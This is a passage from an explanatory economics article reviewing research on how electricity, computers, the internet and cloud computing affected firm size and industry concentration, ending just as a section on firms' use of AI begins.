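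Mergers have the same effect more abruptly. If ten companies with one 50-worker plant each merge into one, average employment per firm rises from 50 to 500, while average employment per plant stays at 50. A census of establishments would show no change, but the largest firm's share of sales would jump.

Jovanovic and Rousseau found that American mergers clustered in the eras of electricity (1894 to about 1929) and information technology (from 1971). They estimated how much capital changed hands on the stock market each year by adding the value of merger targets to half the combined value of firms joining and leaving the market. As a share of the whole market's value, this total was high in both eras and low in between. They think new technologies encourage mergers because a company that needs to make major changes to its equipment and organisation may find it cheaper to buy another company,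 or to sell itself, than to buy new equipment piece by piece.

Electrification and a wave of mergers therefore overlapped, and companies could have grown while their plants shrank. Proving directly that they did would require records linking each plant to its owner from about 1890 to 1940, which the studies of American factories in those decades lack.

### New leaders at the top

A new technology could also favour young companies, since they have no money tied up in old equipment. Jovanovic and Rousseau describe the evidence for this as "mixed, but positive overall".

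Newly listed companies made up an unusually large share of the stock market's value in both eras. Companies also listed sooner after their founding. General Electric took 14 years and General Motors 9, while Intel took 4 and Amazon 3. Pfizer, which became known for mass-producing penicillin in the 1940s, took 95. These are famous survivors, but averages across several thousand companies follow the same pattern. Jovanovic and Rousseau also calculated the average age each year of the most valuable companies, including enough of them to be worth 10% of GDP together. That average was flat or falling in both eras, so younger companies must have been replacing older ones.

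Share prices provide weaker evidence that new technologies favor smaller and younger companies. Since 1885 the smallest listed companies have grown in value about 7.5% a year faster than the largest, but the gap was not noticeably wider in the electricity and IT eras than at other times. If IT favored younger companies, older companies' shares should have done worse than younger ones' after 1971 in industries that later invested heavily in IT. They did, but only when the comparison runs to 1990 or later. Between 1971 and 1975 older companies' shares did better. The sample for electricity has just 56 companies, too few to detect an effect.

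Rising concentration is compatible with this turnover because a top share measures whichever firms are largest at the time, even if those firms change. Conversable Economist's *The Growth of Big Business* (2026) compares the ten largest US companies by sales at 35-year intervals. Five companies on the 1955 list were also on the 1990 list, but only two on the 1990 list were also on the 2025 list. The leaders changed faster in the computer era, while the largest 1% of firms took a growing share of the total.

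### Do the dates fit electricity and computers?

The tax tables begin in 1918, too late to study the effect of steam. The data cover only part of the shift to electricity. The asset series, which gives the best-known figures, begins in 1931, when factories had largely finished adopting electricity. The share of the 100 largest manufacturers was already rising between 1909 and the 1930s, which is equally consistent with a role for electricity or for mergers.

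In the table, concentration in manufacturing rose most between the 1950s and the 1970s, from 70% to 85%, well after electrification had levelled off and mostly before the computer era. In services and trade, the timing matches the adoption of new technology better, since concentration rose most after 1970, when these sectors were installing computers.

A technology's effects can lag behind its adoption, which would help the case for electricity because designing products and factories for mass production may have taken decades. But almost any technology could explain almost any rise if the assumed lag is long enough.

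In the 2022 version of their study, Kwon and colleagues tested technology in general instead. They found that the largest firms' share tended to rise when an industry put a larger proportion of its investment into research and development (R&D) and IT. Among restaurants, for example, concentration began rising around the 1960s, when the big chains appeared. In some branches of manufacturing, concentration rose faster in the 1940s, after factories had expanded to supply the war.

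Large firms might report their R&D spending more thoroughly than small ones, which would create this link artificially, so Kwon and colleagues also used data on breakthrough patents, those with unusual influence on later inventions. Concentration rose with the number of breakthroughs, even after they controlled for the total number of patents. Industries that became more concentrated also grew faster, which is consistent with economies of scale but not with monopolists restricting output. This is decent evidence that technology mattered, but it does not show which technology, since R&D covers everything from new drugs to jet engines.

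### Antitrust since 1980

Much of the debate over concentration in the United States is about the years since 1980. Using census data, Autor and colleagues found that sales became more concentrated across most of the economy, while employment concentration rose less. Concentration rose more in industries where patenting or productivity grew faster, and they interpret this as the most productive firms winning more customers.

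Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, in *From Good to Bad Concentration?* (2020), accept much of that for the 1990s, when leading firms became more productive and price competition was tough. They argue that after 2000, barriers to entry entrenched the leaders, and concentration came with higher prices, lower investment and slower productivity growth. Philippon blames weak antitrust enforcement in particular.

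The long record weakens the case that lax antitrust enforcement drove concentration throughout the century. Kwon and colleagues find no significant relationship between concentration and either the number of cases the Department of Justice brought or its antitrust budget. These are crude measures, because a strict regulator may bring few cases if companies avoid mergers they expect it to block. But companies' profits as a share of sales show no long-run trend, and existing estimates do not show that markups rose before the 1980s. If weak enforcement had let large firms overcharge throughout the century, profit shares or markups should have risen. Regulation did matter in banking, where concentration rose after states and the federal government lifted limits on interstate branches.

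None of this refutes Philippon's account of the period after 2000, since a trend that had one cause for eighty years can later acquire another. Philippon and Gutiérrez have also argued that European markets became more competitive than American ones, partly because European regulators were more independent. Ma and colleagues' finding that sales became concentrated in Europe as well is compatible with this argument. They measure the largest firms' share of a whole economy, and competition among sellers of a particular product can increase while that share rises.

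### Trade, interest rates and demographics

The growth of US trade does not match the rise in concentration, although trade could favour large firms because they are more likely to export. Trade did not expand relative to GDP in the first half of the twentieth century, when manufacturing was becoming more concentrated. It grew quickly from the 1970s, when concentration was rising most in services, which are traded less. Kwon and colleagues also found that sales became more concentrated even with exports excluded.

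Low interest rates could increase concentration if industry leaders can borrow more cheaply than their rivals and invest further ahead. This may have contributed in recent decades, but it fits the timing over the whole century poorly. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau's figures, the real interest rate on short-term business loans averaged about −0.2% from 1931 to 1970 and 2.75% from 1971 to 2003, yet the share of assets held by the top 1% of companies rose substantially in both periods.

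The demographic explanation is that when the workforce grows more slowly, fewer new firms open, so the average firm is older, and older firms tend to be larger. This explanation, too, fits the period since about 1980 better than the decades before it. The American workforce grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s as the baby boomers reached working age, yet the average share of assets held by the top 1% of firms rose from 74% in the 1950s to 85% in the 1970s.

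### What a common trend can identify

Conversable Economist infers from the cross-country data that the pattern probably does not have an American cause, since it appears in so many countries. South Korea industrialised later, and its 100 largest manufacturers went from about 20% of manufacturing output in the early 1970s to 45% in the early 2010s, decades after the main rise in concentration in American manufacturing. The timing seems to depend on when a country industrialises, which favours explanations based on methods of production over ones based on world events.

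Ma and colleagues chose market economies where governments had intervened relatively little, so their data cannot show whether a determined government could have prevented the trend.

Broad causes also need not involve a general-purpose technology. In Zhang Chen's model, as Marginal Revolution describes it, firms grow by searching for better ideas, and large and small firms grow at the same average rate. The largest firms still become more dominant as the economy develops, even without new machines that favour them. Ma and colleagues' automation account does involve technology, but it covers all equipment that became cheaper, from lathes to warehouse software.

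Comparing countries cannot narrow down the causes much further, because rich countries adopted electricity, motor transport and computers within a few decades of one another, while their markets widened and their companies found it easier to raise capital. Isolating the effect of one technology requires comparing industries or firms that differed in their adoption of it.

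## Computers: why early studies found smaller firms and later ones larger

Industries and firms differed widely in how much they spent on computers, so researchers can compare heavy spenders with light ones. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s mostly link spending on information technology to smaller firms, while studies of later decades mostly link it to larger ones. Part of the reversal comes from what researchers measured. Much of the rest seems to come from factories shrinking as they computerised while retail chains grew.

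### Smaller firms, after two or three years

*Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues, 1994) compared IT capital with firm size across American industries from 1976 to 1989. Malone had earlier helped write the electronic-markets argument, so the study partly tested his own prediction. In a 1991 draft, the researchers noted that the average American firm's workforce was shrinking and asked whether computers were partly responsible. They used four measures of size, including employees per firm, sales per firm and employees per establishment. Average size fell after an industry invested in IT, with the largest declines two to three years later.

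A delay is plausible because firms have to reorganise before computers help them much. In *Beyond Computation*, a review from around 2000, Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a medical manufacturer they call MacroMed, which bought computer-controlled machines to make a wider range of products. Its workers kept avoiding product changeovers, as had made sense on the old equipment, and so ran the new machines much like the old ones. The gains came only when managers installed the machines at a new site with a hand-picked group of young employees. In data on more than 600 firms, the productivity benefits of computers roughly equalled their cost over one year but were two to eight times as large over longer periods.

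The same review shows how a computer system can move work from one firm to another. A large hospital could generate 50,000 purchase orders a year, and sales staff at Baxter, a medical supplier, wrote each one by hand, which cost $25 to $35. Baxter spent $30 million on an electronic ordering system that cost about $3 million a year to run and saved $10 to $15 million a year. Once Baxter could see each hospital's stock levels, it began running the hospitals' stockrooms too. The hospitals gave up a task, as the electronic-markets argument predicts, but a large supplier with an expensive system took it over.

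The 1994 model explained more than 95% of the variation in firm size, but IT spending rose almost every year in most industries, so it would have appeared to be related to anything else with a steady trend. *Technology's Effect on Firm Size* (Wood, Shin and Devaraj, 2008) used a similar model for 1985 to 2005 but with percentage changes from year to year, which removes most of the trend. This model explained 30% of the variation in manufacturing and under 9% in retail and services. In manufacturing, a 10% rise in IT spending led to plants about 1.5% smaller by the third year. This effect is small, since IT spending grew by an average of 5.5% a year.

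### Software that rivals cannot buy

Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, studied the leaders of each industry instead of the average firm. The paper focuses on proprietary IT, meaning systems that a firm writes itself or has built to order. Rivals cannot buy these systems, which can therefore raise the leading firms' productivity without helping other firms.

Bessen found a strong link between proprietary IT and the rise in the concentration of US industries, with the four largest firms in each industry gaining disproportionately. Bessen attributes "most" of the growth in concentration to proprietary IT ("much" in the working paper). According to Bessen's *Unlocking Frontier Technology* (2021), firms spent $234 billion in 2019 on custom software and software for their own use, nearly as much as they invested in non-IT industrial equipment. The large technology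 companies employ only a small share of the people who write software, so these findings mostly concern ordinary retailers, banks and manufacturers.

A firm that already dominates its industry can afford more software, so size could lead to IT spending rather than the reverse. Bessen therefore used an instrumental variable, the share of an industry's jobs that people do sitting down. People in sedentary jobs are more likely to work at a computer, and industries with many such jobs adopted IT earlier and more heavily. The share comes from the 2000 census and a classification of nearly 14,000 job titles by how sedentary they are. The method assumes that the share of sedentary jobs in an industry affects its concentration only through IT.

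That assumption may be wrong, because industries with many desk jobs differ from others in many ways. They may do more research, for example, and Kwon and colleagues found that rising concentration goes with investment in research and development as well as in IT. Desk work may also be easier than production-line work to move to another company or country. If either of these differences raised concentration, the method would wrongly attribute the increase to software. The instrument also cannot separate custom software from ordinary software, because people who work at desks use both.

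French data avoid some of these problems because they record hardware and software investment for individual firms. Lashkari and colleagues found that, within the same industry, larger firms used IT more intensively across the whole size range. They then estimated how French firms combine IT with other inputs, and simulated the effect of the fall in IT prices after 1990. The simulation reproduced about half of the rise in concentration and about half of the shift in sales towards firms that spend a small share of their revenue on wages.

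Their estimates imply that IT and labour complement each other. When IT gets cheaper, labour's share rises in a typical firm, because firms replace too few workers with computers to reduce it. Meanwhile, sales move to large firms, where labour's share is lower. These changes offset each other, so labour's share in France as a whole looks stable. The "about half" figure is what cheaper IT could explain if the model is right, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between firms that did and did not face lower IT prices.

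### Copying the best shop

The most detailed study of American firms, *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023), uses confidential census records on about 5,000 firms. In its model, a firm has sites in several cities, some more efficient than others, and IT lets the firm copy its best site's routines at the others. CVS, for example, used IT to introduce the same digital process in 4,000 pharmacies.

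Suppose a chain has three shops that each sell 100 units a day, using 8, 10 and 12 hours of staff time respectively. Software then lets all three sell that many with 8 hours each.

| | Units sold | Staff hours | Hours per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three shops, before | 300 | 30 | 10 |
| Three shops, after copying | 300 | 24 | 8 |
| Four shops, after copying | 400 | 32 | 8 |
| Five shops, after copying | 500 | 40 | 8 |

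With a fourth shop, the chain sells a third more with only 7% more staff time, an example of what economists call scale without mass. If it had stayed at three shops, it would have cut staff time by a fifth, so IT can raise or lower employment depending on how far the chain expands. Two features of the model limit the expansion. Firms commit to their IT spending before they know how efficient their rivals will be, and each extra city adds more overhead than the last.

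Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang summarised the estimates from the paper's first version in an article for ProMarket. The data cover 2004 to 2013, and the main measure is IT spending per worker. An extra $60 per worker was associated with about two more employees and $1 million more in sales per firm. A 1% rise in IT spending per worker was associated with a 0.1% fall in payroll as a share of sales and a 0.03% rise in the number of sites. Taken literally, these estimates imply that a firm that doubled its IT spending per worker would reduce its payroll share by about 7% but add only 2% more sites. The effect on payroll share is substantial, but the effect on sites is small for a theory in which new sites account for most of firms' growth.

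The effects of IT spending varied with firm size. The researchers divided the firms in each industry into five groups by sales. Employment rose with IT spending in all five groups, and rose proportionally more among smaller firms. Sales rose clearly only among the larger ones. Payroll as a share of sales fell in the top three groups, while the estimate for the smallest firms was positive but imprecise. This may reconcile the American results with the French ones, because the typical firm in any country is small.

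The revised paper, written with Georgios Petropoulos, makes a weaker claim about jobs. The first version's abstract, from 2023, called IT one of the main causes of the increase in firm size. The new abstract reports higher sales and concentration, "with smaller and more ambiguous effects on employment". In slides from July 2025, the researchers still conclude that IT makes firms larger. They also find that industries that adopted IT faster between 2004 and 2013 became more concentrated in both sales and jobs.

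To argue that IT causes the growth, they borrow Bessen's measure of sedentary work for 264 industries. It suits their question less well because every firm in an industry has the same value. The instrument can show that firms in computer-heavy industries grew, but not that the firms that spent most on IT grew more than others in the same industry, which is the difference the copying mechanism concerns. They also compare changes in the same firms over periods of up to five years. This does bear on the copying mechanism, although a firm that expects to grow may buy computers in advance.

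Measuring IT per worker creates a different problem, because a firm that cuts staff and keeps the same IT budget spends more on IT per worker. Some firms that appear to invest heavily in IT will therefore have just shrunk, which lowers the estimated effect on employment but barely changes the estimate for sales. The researchers also relate IT spending to the following year's size, which should reduce the distortion. Scale without mass is probably real, since payroll falls a lot relative to sales, and most clearly in the firms where the theory predicts it. The exact gap between sales and jobs is uncertain.

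### Average firms and growing firms

Industry averages could hide the growth of firms that invested in computers, just as average plant size could fall while the plants that electrified grew. But the type of data cannot explain the reversal alone. Bessen used industry data and still found that the leading firms gained, while *Do Large Firms Become Smaller by Using Information Technology?* followed 277 individual manufacturers for nine years and found that IT eventually made them smaller. According to the study, a growing firm has more to coordinate, so it buys more IT. The IT then lowers its coordination costs, and the firm later shrinks. Lorin Hitt's 1999 study, which also used data on individual firms, found that those with more IT did less of their production in-house.

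Given this sequence, part of the correlation between firm size and IT must come from growing firms buying computers, so the correlation alone does not prove that computers make firms grow. The sequence also fits the French finding that large firms use IT most intensively, although the French researchers conclude that cheaper IT then helps those firms expand.

The early studies and Bessen's also measure different things. An industry's average firm can shrink while its four largest gain market share, so the early finding of smaller firms and Bessen's finding of more concentration can both be correct.

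### Jobs and sales

Whether the later studies count workers or sales affects how much growth they find. That choice explains much less of the early result, because the 1994 study included sales per firm among its four measures.

Wood and colleagues also looked at value added per establishment, which is what a site produces minus what it buys from others. In manufacturing, a 10% rise in IT spending reduced value added by about 2.2% by the third year, more than it reduced employment. If computers had only replaced workers, value added would have held up. The fall suggests that plants were buying in work they had previously done themselves, as the electronic-markets argument predicts. However, falling prices for manufactured goods would have a similar effect, and the estimates are too imprecise to put much weight on the difference between the falls in value added and employment.

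### Factories and shops

Wood and colleagues' main finding was that computers had opposite effects in different sectors. Their data cover 19 manufacturing industries and 18 in retail and services. Their year-by-year estimates, added together, give the total effect of a one-off 10% rise in IT spending on workers per establishment.

| Years after the rise | Manufacturing | Retail and services |
|---|---|---|
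| 1 | −0.6% | +0.3% |
| 2 | −1.3% | +0.3% |
| 3 | −1.4% | 0.0% |
| 4 | −0.4% | 0.0% |

They attribute this to how firms earn revenue. A manufacturer can often sell the same amount with fewer people, so it uses IT to cut staff or buy parts from other firms. A consultancy needs billable hours and a retailer needs staff in its shops, so they use IT to manage more people. They report that larger average size went with higher profitability in 15 of the 18 retail and service industries, but found no significant positive link in 16 of the 19 manufacturing industries. This is consistent with their account, although profitable industries may just be able to afford more staff.

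Data from mostly earlier years show the same pattern that Wood and colleagues found. Albert Wenger, a student of Brynjolfsson's who began a thesis on IT and firm size in 1996, retyped many of the figures from printed census reports that ended in 1992. He recounts on his blog, Continuations, that IT was associated with smaller units in manufacturing, where flexible machines and cheaper coordination mattered most. In retail and services it was associated with larger units, and he thought the main influence there was the growing value of a company's information.

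However, Wood and colleagues point out that the 1994 study also found a negative relationship in services. Its charts did not show service firms shrinking as manufacturers did, and its model was the one with the strong trends, so the later estimates are probably more reliable. But the positive effect in services is also fragile, since it is statistically significant only in the first year and only for employment.

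The effects in the table are also far too small to explain how much factories shrank. In Wood and colleagues' data, the average manufacturing plant had only about half as many workers in 2005 as in 1986. Their estimates imply that IT spending growth of 5.5% a year would have reduced plant size by about 4% over that period. Some of the measured decline may come from a change in the government's industry codes in the late 1990s, which distorted the 1998 figures so badly that the researchers left that year out. Even so, most of the decline must have had other causes. Wood and colleagues also suggest that the effects fade because firms that did not invest catch up. Industry averages cannot show whether this happened, and the simpler reading is that an industry's plants drift back towards the size they would have been anyway.

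For services, the table probably understates the effect, because it counts workers per establishment, and American firms grew after 1990 mainly by adding establishments. Wood and colleagues defend their measure on the grounds that the numbers of firms and establishments are over 97% correlated, but the number of establishments per firm can still change slowly even when the correlation is that high.

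Studies of whole firms have similar results. The slides by Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues show average employment per firm falling in manufacturing over the decades and rising in wholesale, retail and services. Between 1977 and 2013, the share of jobs held by the largest tenth of firms grew by about 23% in retail, 19% in wholesale and 8% in services. These sectors, along with finance, also had the fastest growth in IT spending.

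Dividing the economy into two sectors may be too crude. The U.S. Department of Commerce studied 46 industries to see whether IT changed the share of employees working in separate administrative units, such as head offices. The size and direction of the relationship varied by industry, and the department found no trend across the economy. If computers had simply made management cheaper or managers unnecessary, a common pattern should have appeared.

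### Custom software and bought-in computers

Bessen's argument suggests another reason for the reversal. Early business computers were mostly equipment that any firm could buy, so they should have done little to separate leading firms from the rest. Later, leading firms built software that others could not.

The early studies cannot test this because they treated IT as one category. Brynjolfsson and Hitt defined it as computers and related communications equipment. Wood and colleagues added software but did not distinguish custom programs from packages. Three later estimates differ widely on how much of the rise in concentration software explains.

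| Estimate | What it explains | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Bessen | Concentration within US industries | Most |
| Lashkari and colleagues | Concentration in France since 1990 | About half |
| Jiang and Rubinton | Sales share of the largest 1% of US firms | About a fifth |

The estimates use different measures of concentration, and the French one covers all IT, so they do not directly contradict each other. But it is hard to conclude more from them than that software mattered.

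Custom and bought-in technology are also hard to separate, because a firm may develop its own way of organising production around machines that its rivals could buy too. MacroMed's rivals could have bought similar machines, but its managers had the factory windows painted black so that competitors could not see how production was organised at the new site. Brynjolfsson and Yang compared companies' stock-market values with their assets and estimated that each dollar of IT capital came with $4 to $19 of unrecorded assets, such as new processes and staff training. If organisation matters this much, large firms could also have gained from ordinary computers, and spending on custom software may partly be a sign of good management.

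### The years studied

The sector studied seems to matter more than the period. In manufacturing, IT was associated with smaller firms in 1976 to 1989 and with smaller plants in 1985 to 2005. In retail and services, Wenger's figures and those of Wood and colleagues both point to larger units, even though Wenger's data end in 1992. These results weaken the simplest explanation, which is that computers changed, perhaps helping firms to buy from outsiders in the 1980s and to run national chains in the 2000s.

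The studies gave each sector a different weight. Wood and colleagues describe the 1994 sample as mainly manufacturing firms. By the time they wrote, retail and services employed about 80% of private-sector workers and manufacturing about 15%. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues draw on surveys of the whole private economy outside farming, so manufacturers have much less influence on their results. Even if computers had the same effect within each sector in both periods, a study of mostly factories could find the opposite of a study of mostly shops and offices.

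The evidence best supports the explanation based on differences between manufacturing and services. The next best supported is that some studies measured average firm size and others measured the largest firms' share. The evidence doesn't show whether the two sectors differ because of how they earn revenue, as Wood and colleagues believe, or because service firms can copy a routine to new sites more easily than factories can. Both would produce the same pattern in employment. Researchers could tell them apart with firm-level data by comparing how much of each firm's growth came from new sites in manufacturing and in services.

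The American firm-level estimates also stop in 2013, when the Census Bureau discontinued the survey of IT spending they rely on. They include only the early years of cloud computing. Firms that rent computing this way instead of buying it shift the fixed cost to the provider.

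## The internet: outsourcing, national chains and rented computing

American businesses took up the internet in large numbers from about 1995, and its main effect was to make it cheaper to send information to suppliers, customers and other branches of the same company. By the reasoning in Coase's footnote about the telephone, cheaper messages between companies should make firms smaller, and cheaper messages within a company should make them larger. Most studies of computers could not separate these effects because they counted all spending on information technology (IT) together. In one survey about the internet, however, factories reported whom they were exchanging information with.

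### Factories that sold more to outsiders

A plant that makes brackets can send them to a sister plant for assembly or sell them to another company. *Production Chain Organization in the Digital Age* (Forman and McElheran, 2025) uses confidential census records to compare how more than 5,600 American plants divided their output between their own company and other companies in 1992 and 2002, before and after the internet spread. It uses a 1999 survey to count the kinds of information, such as demand projections, that each plant shared online with customers, with suppliers and with other units of its own company.

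Plants that shared more with outsiders sent a smaller proportion of their output to other plants in the same firm. *Firm Organization in the Digital Age*, a 2018 draft, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in sharing went with a fall of roughly 8% in that proportion. The fall is little more than one percentage point, since the proportion was only 14% in 1992. Across all the plants, it dropped to 12% by 2002. Using networks to coordinate within the company made no difference.

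This is what the electronic-markets argument predicts, and an earlier draft, *The Digital Reorganization of Firm Boundaries* (2013), explains how it could work. If a customer can see when goods left the factory, the two companies can write the shipping date into their contract, and the supplier can't blame the haulier for its own delays. A customer who can see the supplier's stock also has less reason to exaggerate its orders during a shortage. The internet may have eased the hold-up problem too, because an internet connection works with any partner, while older electronic links between companies often required a private network that a powerful customer could insist on and then control.

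The timing is consistent with the internet having caused the change. In the *Online Appendix for Production Chain Organization in the Digital Age*, Forman and McElheran find no significant shift in 1993 and 1994 among the plants that later went online. They also estimate the effect using three instrumental variables, including the local cost of providing telecommunications. These estimates have the same direction as the ordinary one but are implausibly large. In the ordinary estimate, going from sharing nothing to sharing everything on the survey's list cuts the in-house proportion by 6 percentage points. With all three instruments, the cut is 33 points, which is impossible for a plant that keeps only 14% in-house. The effect seems to vary a lot between plants, which may explain part of the gap, but the 6-point estimate is easier to believe.

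The effect also appears only in plants that already sold both to sister plants and to outsiders. In a wider sample of about 20,000 plants it is too small to distinguish from zero, and when Forman and McElheran add the plants up into whole companies it disappears. These wider comparisons are weaker evidence because they cover a single year and cannot follow a plant over time. The internet seems to have shifted business between two channels that a plant already had, without leading many companies to start outsourcing. The finding supports the coordination view in Coase's sense, because firms organised fewer transactions internally. But it is little evidence on whether firms shrank, since a plant that sells its brackets to an outsider instead of a sister plant employs as many people as before.

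### Large companies did not fade away

If companies had outsourced on a large scale, large employers should have lost jobs to small ones. Dosi, Gambardella and colleagues (2007), in *Technological revolutions and the evolution of industrial structures*, looked for signs of this, partly in response to Langlois's argument that the large integrated firm was becoming less important. They compiled the share of employment in firms with 500 or more workers. The figures for the two periods below come from statistical sources with different coverage, so only changes within a column are meaningful.

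| Country | Before the commercial internet | As the internet spread |
|---|---|---|
| France | 55.3% (1977) to 44.7% (1990) | 35.7% (1996) to 36.2% (2001) |
| United Kingdom | 54.3% (1977) to 40.9% (1990) | 32.8% (1996) to 32.6% (2001) |
| Italy | 33.4% (1981) to 26.2% (1991) | 17.9% (1996) to 16.4% (2001) |
| United States | 47.5% (1977) to 41.3% (1982) | 47.0% (1992) to 49.3% (2003) |

The role of large firms shrank considerably before the internet arrived and very little afterwards. In the United States it grew. Five or ten years may be too short for companies to reorganise, but the plants Forman and McElheran studied had changed by 2002.

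Dosi and colleagues accept that outsourcing grew, but they argue that when a product consists of modules from many suppliers, a company still has to design the overall system, coordinate the suppliers and develop the next generation. Large firms usually do this. They suggest that managing a supply chain may be harder than running the whole process in-house.

Their evidence bears only loosely on the internet, because they do not compare firms that used it heavily with firms that did not. They also treat a firm's size as a rough guide to how many transactions it handles internally, although a firm can outsource more and still grow. Still, they find no breakup of large employers in four countries, which anyone who expected the internet to cause one has to explain.

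### Who decides inside the company

The effects are hard to predict partly because "information technology" covers both communication and access to information, which can shift power in opposite directions. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with ambassadors and nurses. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because asking the government at home took too long, and they lost that power when communication became faster. Nurses gained power because easier access to medical information lets them diagnose complaints that used to need a doctor.

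A firm can train its workers to solve problems themselves or have them ask a manager. Suppose a fault stops a production line five times a year. Training a worker to fix it costs 20 a year, and asking the plant manager costs 6 each time, or 30 a year, so the firm trains the worker. If instant messaging cuts the cost of asking to 2 each time, or 10 a year, the firm drops the training and lets the manager decide. If a searchable database then cuts the cost of training to 8 a year, the decision goes back to the worker.

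Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing plants in the United States and Europe. Where a plant had software that brought the company's orders, stocks and accounts into one system, its manager had more say over investment, hiring and new products. Where it had computer-aided design and manufacturing, workers decided more for themselves and each plant manager supervised more people. Internal company networks instead moved decisions up from workers to plant managers and from plant managers to head office.

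Better-run companies might buy more software, so the researchers looked for outside influences on adoption. For the integrated systems, they used a plant's distance from Walldorf, Germany, where the leading supplier, SAP, is based, because companies nearer to it adopted the software more. For internal networks, they used differences in telecommunications prices caused by national regulation. Both methods strengthened the results.

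The study does not measure firm size, but it bears on the argument that easier supervision lets firms grow. The tools that let a manager supervise more people also made workers more independent. Internal networks had no clear effect on the number of people a manager supervised, but they let head office make decisions for distant sites, which is useful to a company that wants to run many sites the same way.

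### One chain in many towns

Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2023), in *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, find that between 1977 and 2013, firms in the industries that became more concentrated grew by serving more places, not by employing many more people in each place. Retail chains and restaurant groups grow this way. The largest firms' share of all American jobs stayed roughly stable, in line with the long-run record.

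This kind of growth can make a market more concentrated nationally but less concentrated locally, as when the leader in the eleven-firm example started delivering to its rivals' towns. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, report that this happened across much of the United States between 1990 and 2014. They used a commercial database of sales and employment at individual establishments, which are classified into more than 15,000 narrowly defined industries. National concentration rose while concentration within metropolitan areas, counties and ZIP codes (postal areas) fell, and the smaller the area, the faster it fell. Industries with both trends accounted for 43% of employment.

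Chains drove much of this. In 1990 the largest firm in an industry had a site in 5.4% of local markets, weighted by employment, and by 2014 it had one in 15.5%. When Walmart opened a shop, the local Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell by about 1,500 points on the 10,000-point scale and stayed lower for at least seven years. The number of shops in Walmart's industry rose by about 0.75 per opening, so roughly one existing shop closed for every four that Walmart opened. Outside retail, the concrete maker Cemex lowered the index by about 1,000 points when it entered an area, though the effect faded after seven years.

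Part of the result follows from arithmetic. Suppose a town has n equal shops, and a newcomer takes a share s of sales, drawing evenly on all of them. If nobody closes, the index falls whenever s is less than 2/(n + 1). With one shop it always falls, and with three it falls unless the newcomer takes at least half of all sales. About 90% of the local markets in the database had three firms or fewer. In markets that small, a chain raises concentration only if it becomes dominant or drives others out of business.

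In some industries that did happen. Where local concentration was rising, the arrival of the top firm lowered it at first, but within four or five years it was higher than it would have been otherwise. These industries had slightly more than a quarter of the jobs in industries that were concentrating nationally.

### Did local concentration really fall?

In slides discussing the paper, Decker (2020), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, said its key insight was that the relevant market is local in many industries. It is less certain that the database is good enough. Decker and two co-authors had earlier found that it counts many tiny businesses that the official statistics omit, and others have noted that it can be slow to record closures. If closed shops stay on the list, towns look more competitive than they are.

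Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues reply that county employment in the database has a correlation of over 0.98 with official figures, and that the two show no sign of diverging. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees does not change the findings. They add that the fall in concentration after a chain arrives lasts for seven years, longer than a delay in recording closures should last. This is a good response to the concern about slow records, but it is less convincing for closures that are never recorded.

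*Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales* (Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen, 2023) presents a harder challenge. Its census data show that both sales and jobs became more concentrated within a given industry and county between 1992 and 2017. Average local job concentration still fell by about 7%, because people moved from manufacturing into services, where local employment is less concentrated. Without that move, it would have risen by about 9%.

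That shift cannot account for much of what Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found, because they average the changes within each local market, so the two studies conflict. Different definitions of an industry probably don't explain the conflict, since Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues get the same pattern when they use counties or much broader industries. The most likely reason is the difference in databases, and the census is safer to rely on.

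The findings also depend on which stores count as Walmart's competitors. A hardware shop that closes because of a new Walmart belongs to a different industry in the database, so its closure doesn't change the index for discount stores. The comparison also leaves out rivals in the next ZIP code, and Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues find more closures when they look at whole counties.

The dispute matters for competition and prices, but much less for firm size. Both sides agree that national concentration rose, and the spread of chains to new places fits scale bias through copied routines. The internet's role is uncertain. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues do not measure technology, and Kwon and colleagues find that retail concentration began rising strongly after the 1970s, well before the commercial internet, and continued to rise through the internet years.

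### Renting computers by the hour

Until the mid-2000s, an internet start-up usually had to buy or lease servers before it had any customers, and it needed enough of them for the busiest day it hoped to have. In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing power through Amazon Web Services and charging by use. This turned a fixed cost into a running cost for Amazon's customers, much as buying electricity had done for factories that used to generate their own.

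The gain from renting is greatest when most new businesses fail. Suppose investors back ten start-ups, knowing that one will succeed but not which. If each has to buy servers for 50,000, the investors spend 500,000 before they find out. If each can rent enough capacity for a trial for 5,000, the trials cost 50,000, and the survivor might then spend 80,000 renting at full scale. The survivor pays more than if it had bought its own servers, but the total is 130,000.

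Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, studied how investors responded by comparing start-ups in the industries where Amazon's service cut costs the most with start-ups in other industries, before and after it appeared. First investments became smaller in the industries that benefited. Investors also moved towards what they call "spray and pray", which means putting a little money into many companies, supervising them lightly and abandoning more of them. A larger share of the money went to products that a company can test quickly and cheaply, and a smaller share went to complex technologies, where early tests cost more and reveal less.

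This fits the fixed-cost view best of the three, because the computers were much the same and the change was in who had to pay for them up front. It also fits the coordination view's prediction that companies will start smaller when they can buy what they need in small amounts.

But it is weak evidence about the economy as a whole. Venture capitalists back only a small fraction of new companies. Dosi and colleagues put the total at around 500,000 a year in the United States even before Amazon's service existed, and Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues cite research showing that firm entry has been declining. Companies that start small can also still grow large, because they can add rented capacity as fast as they add customers. And renting a server doesn't reduce the cost of writing the software that runs on it, the fixed cost that Bessen links to the growth of industry leaders.

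## Companies that use AI: market shares, staff numbers and new firms

A company can rent an AI model by the month or pay only for what it uses, so AI should be easier for small firms to afford than custom software was. Large firms still use it more. It is less clear whether they have gained market share as a result. American industries that hired more AI specialists became more concentrated in the 2010s, but the link has almost vanished since 2019. Start-ups have become more numerous and have begun to employ fewer people each.

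### Which firms use AI

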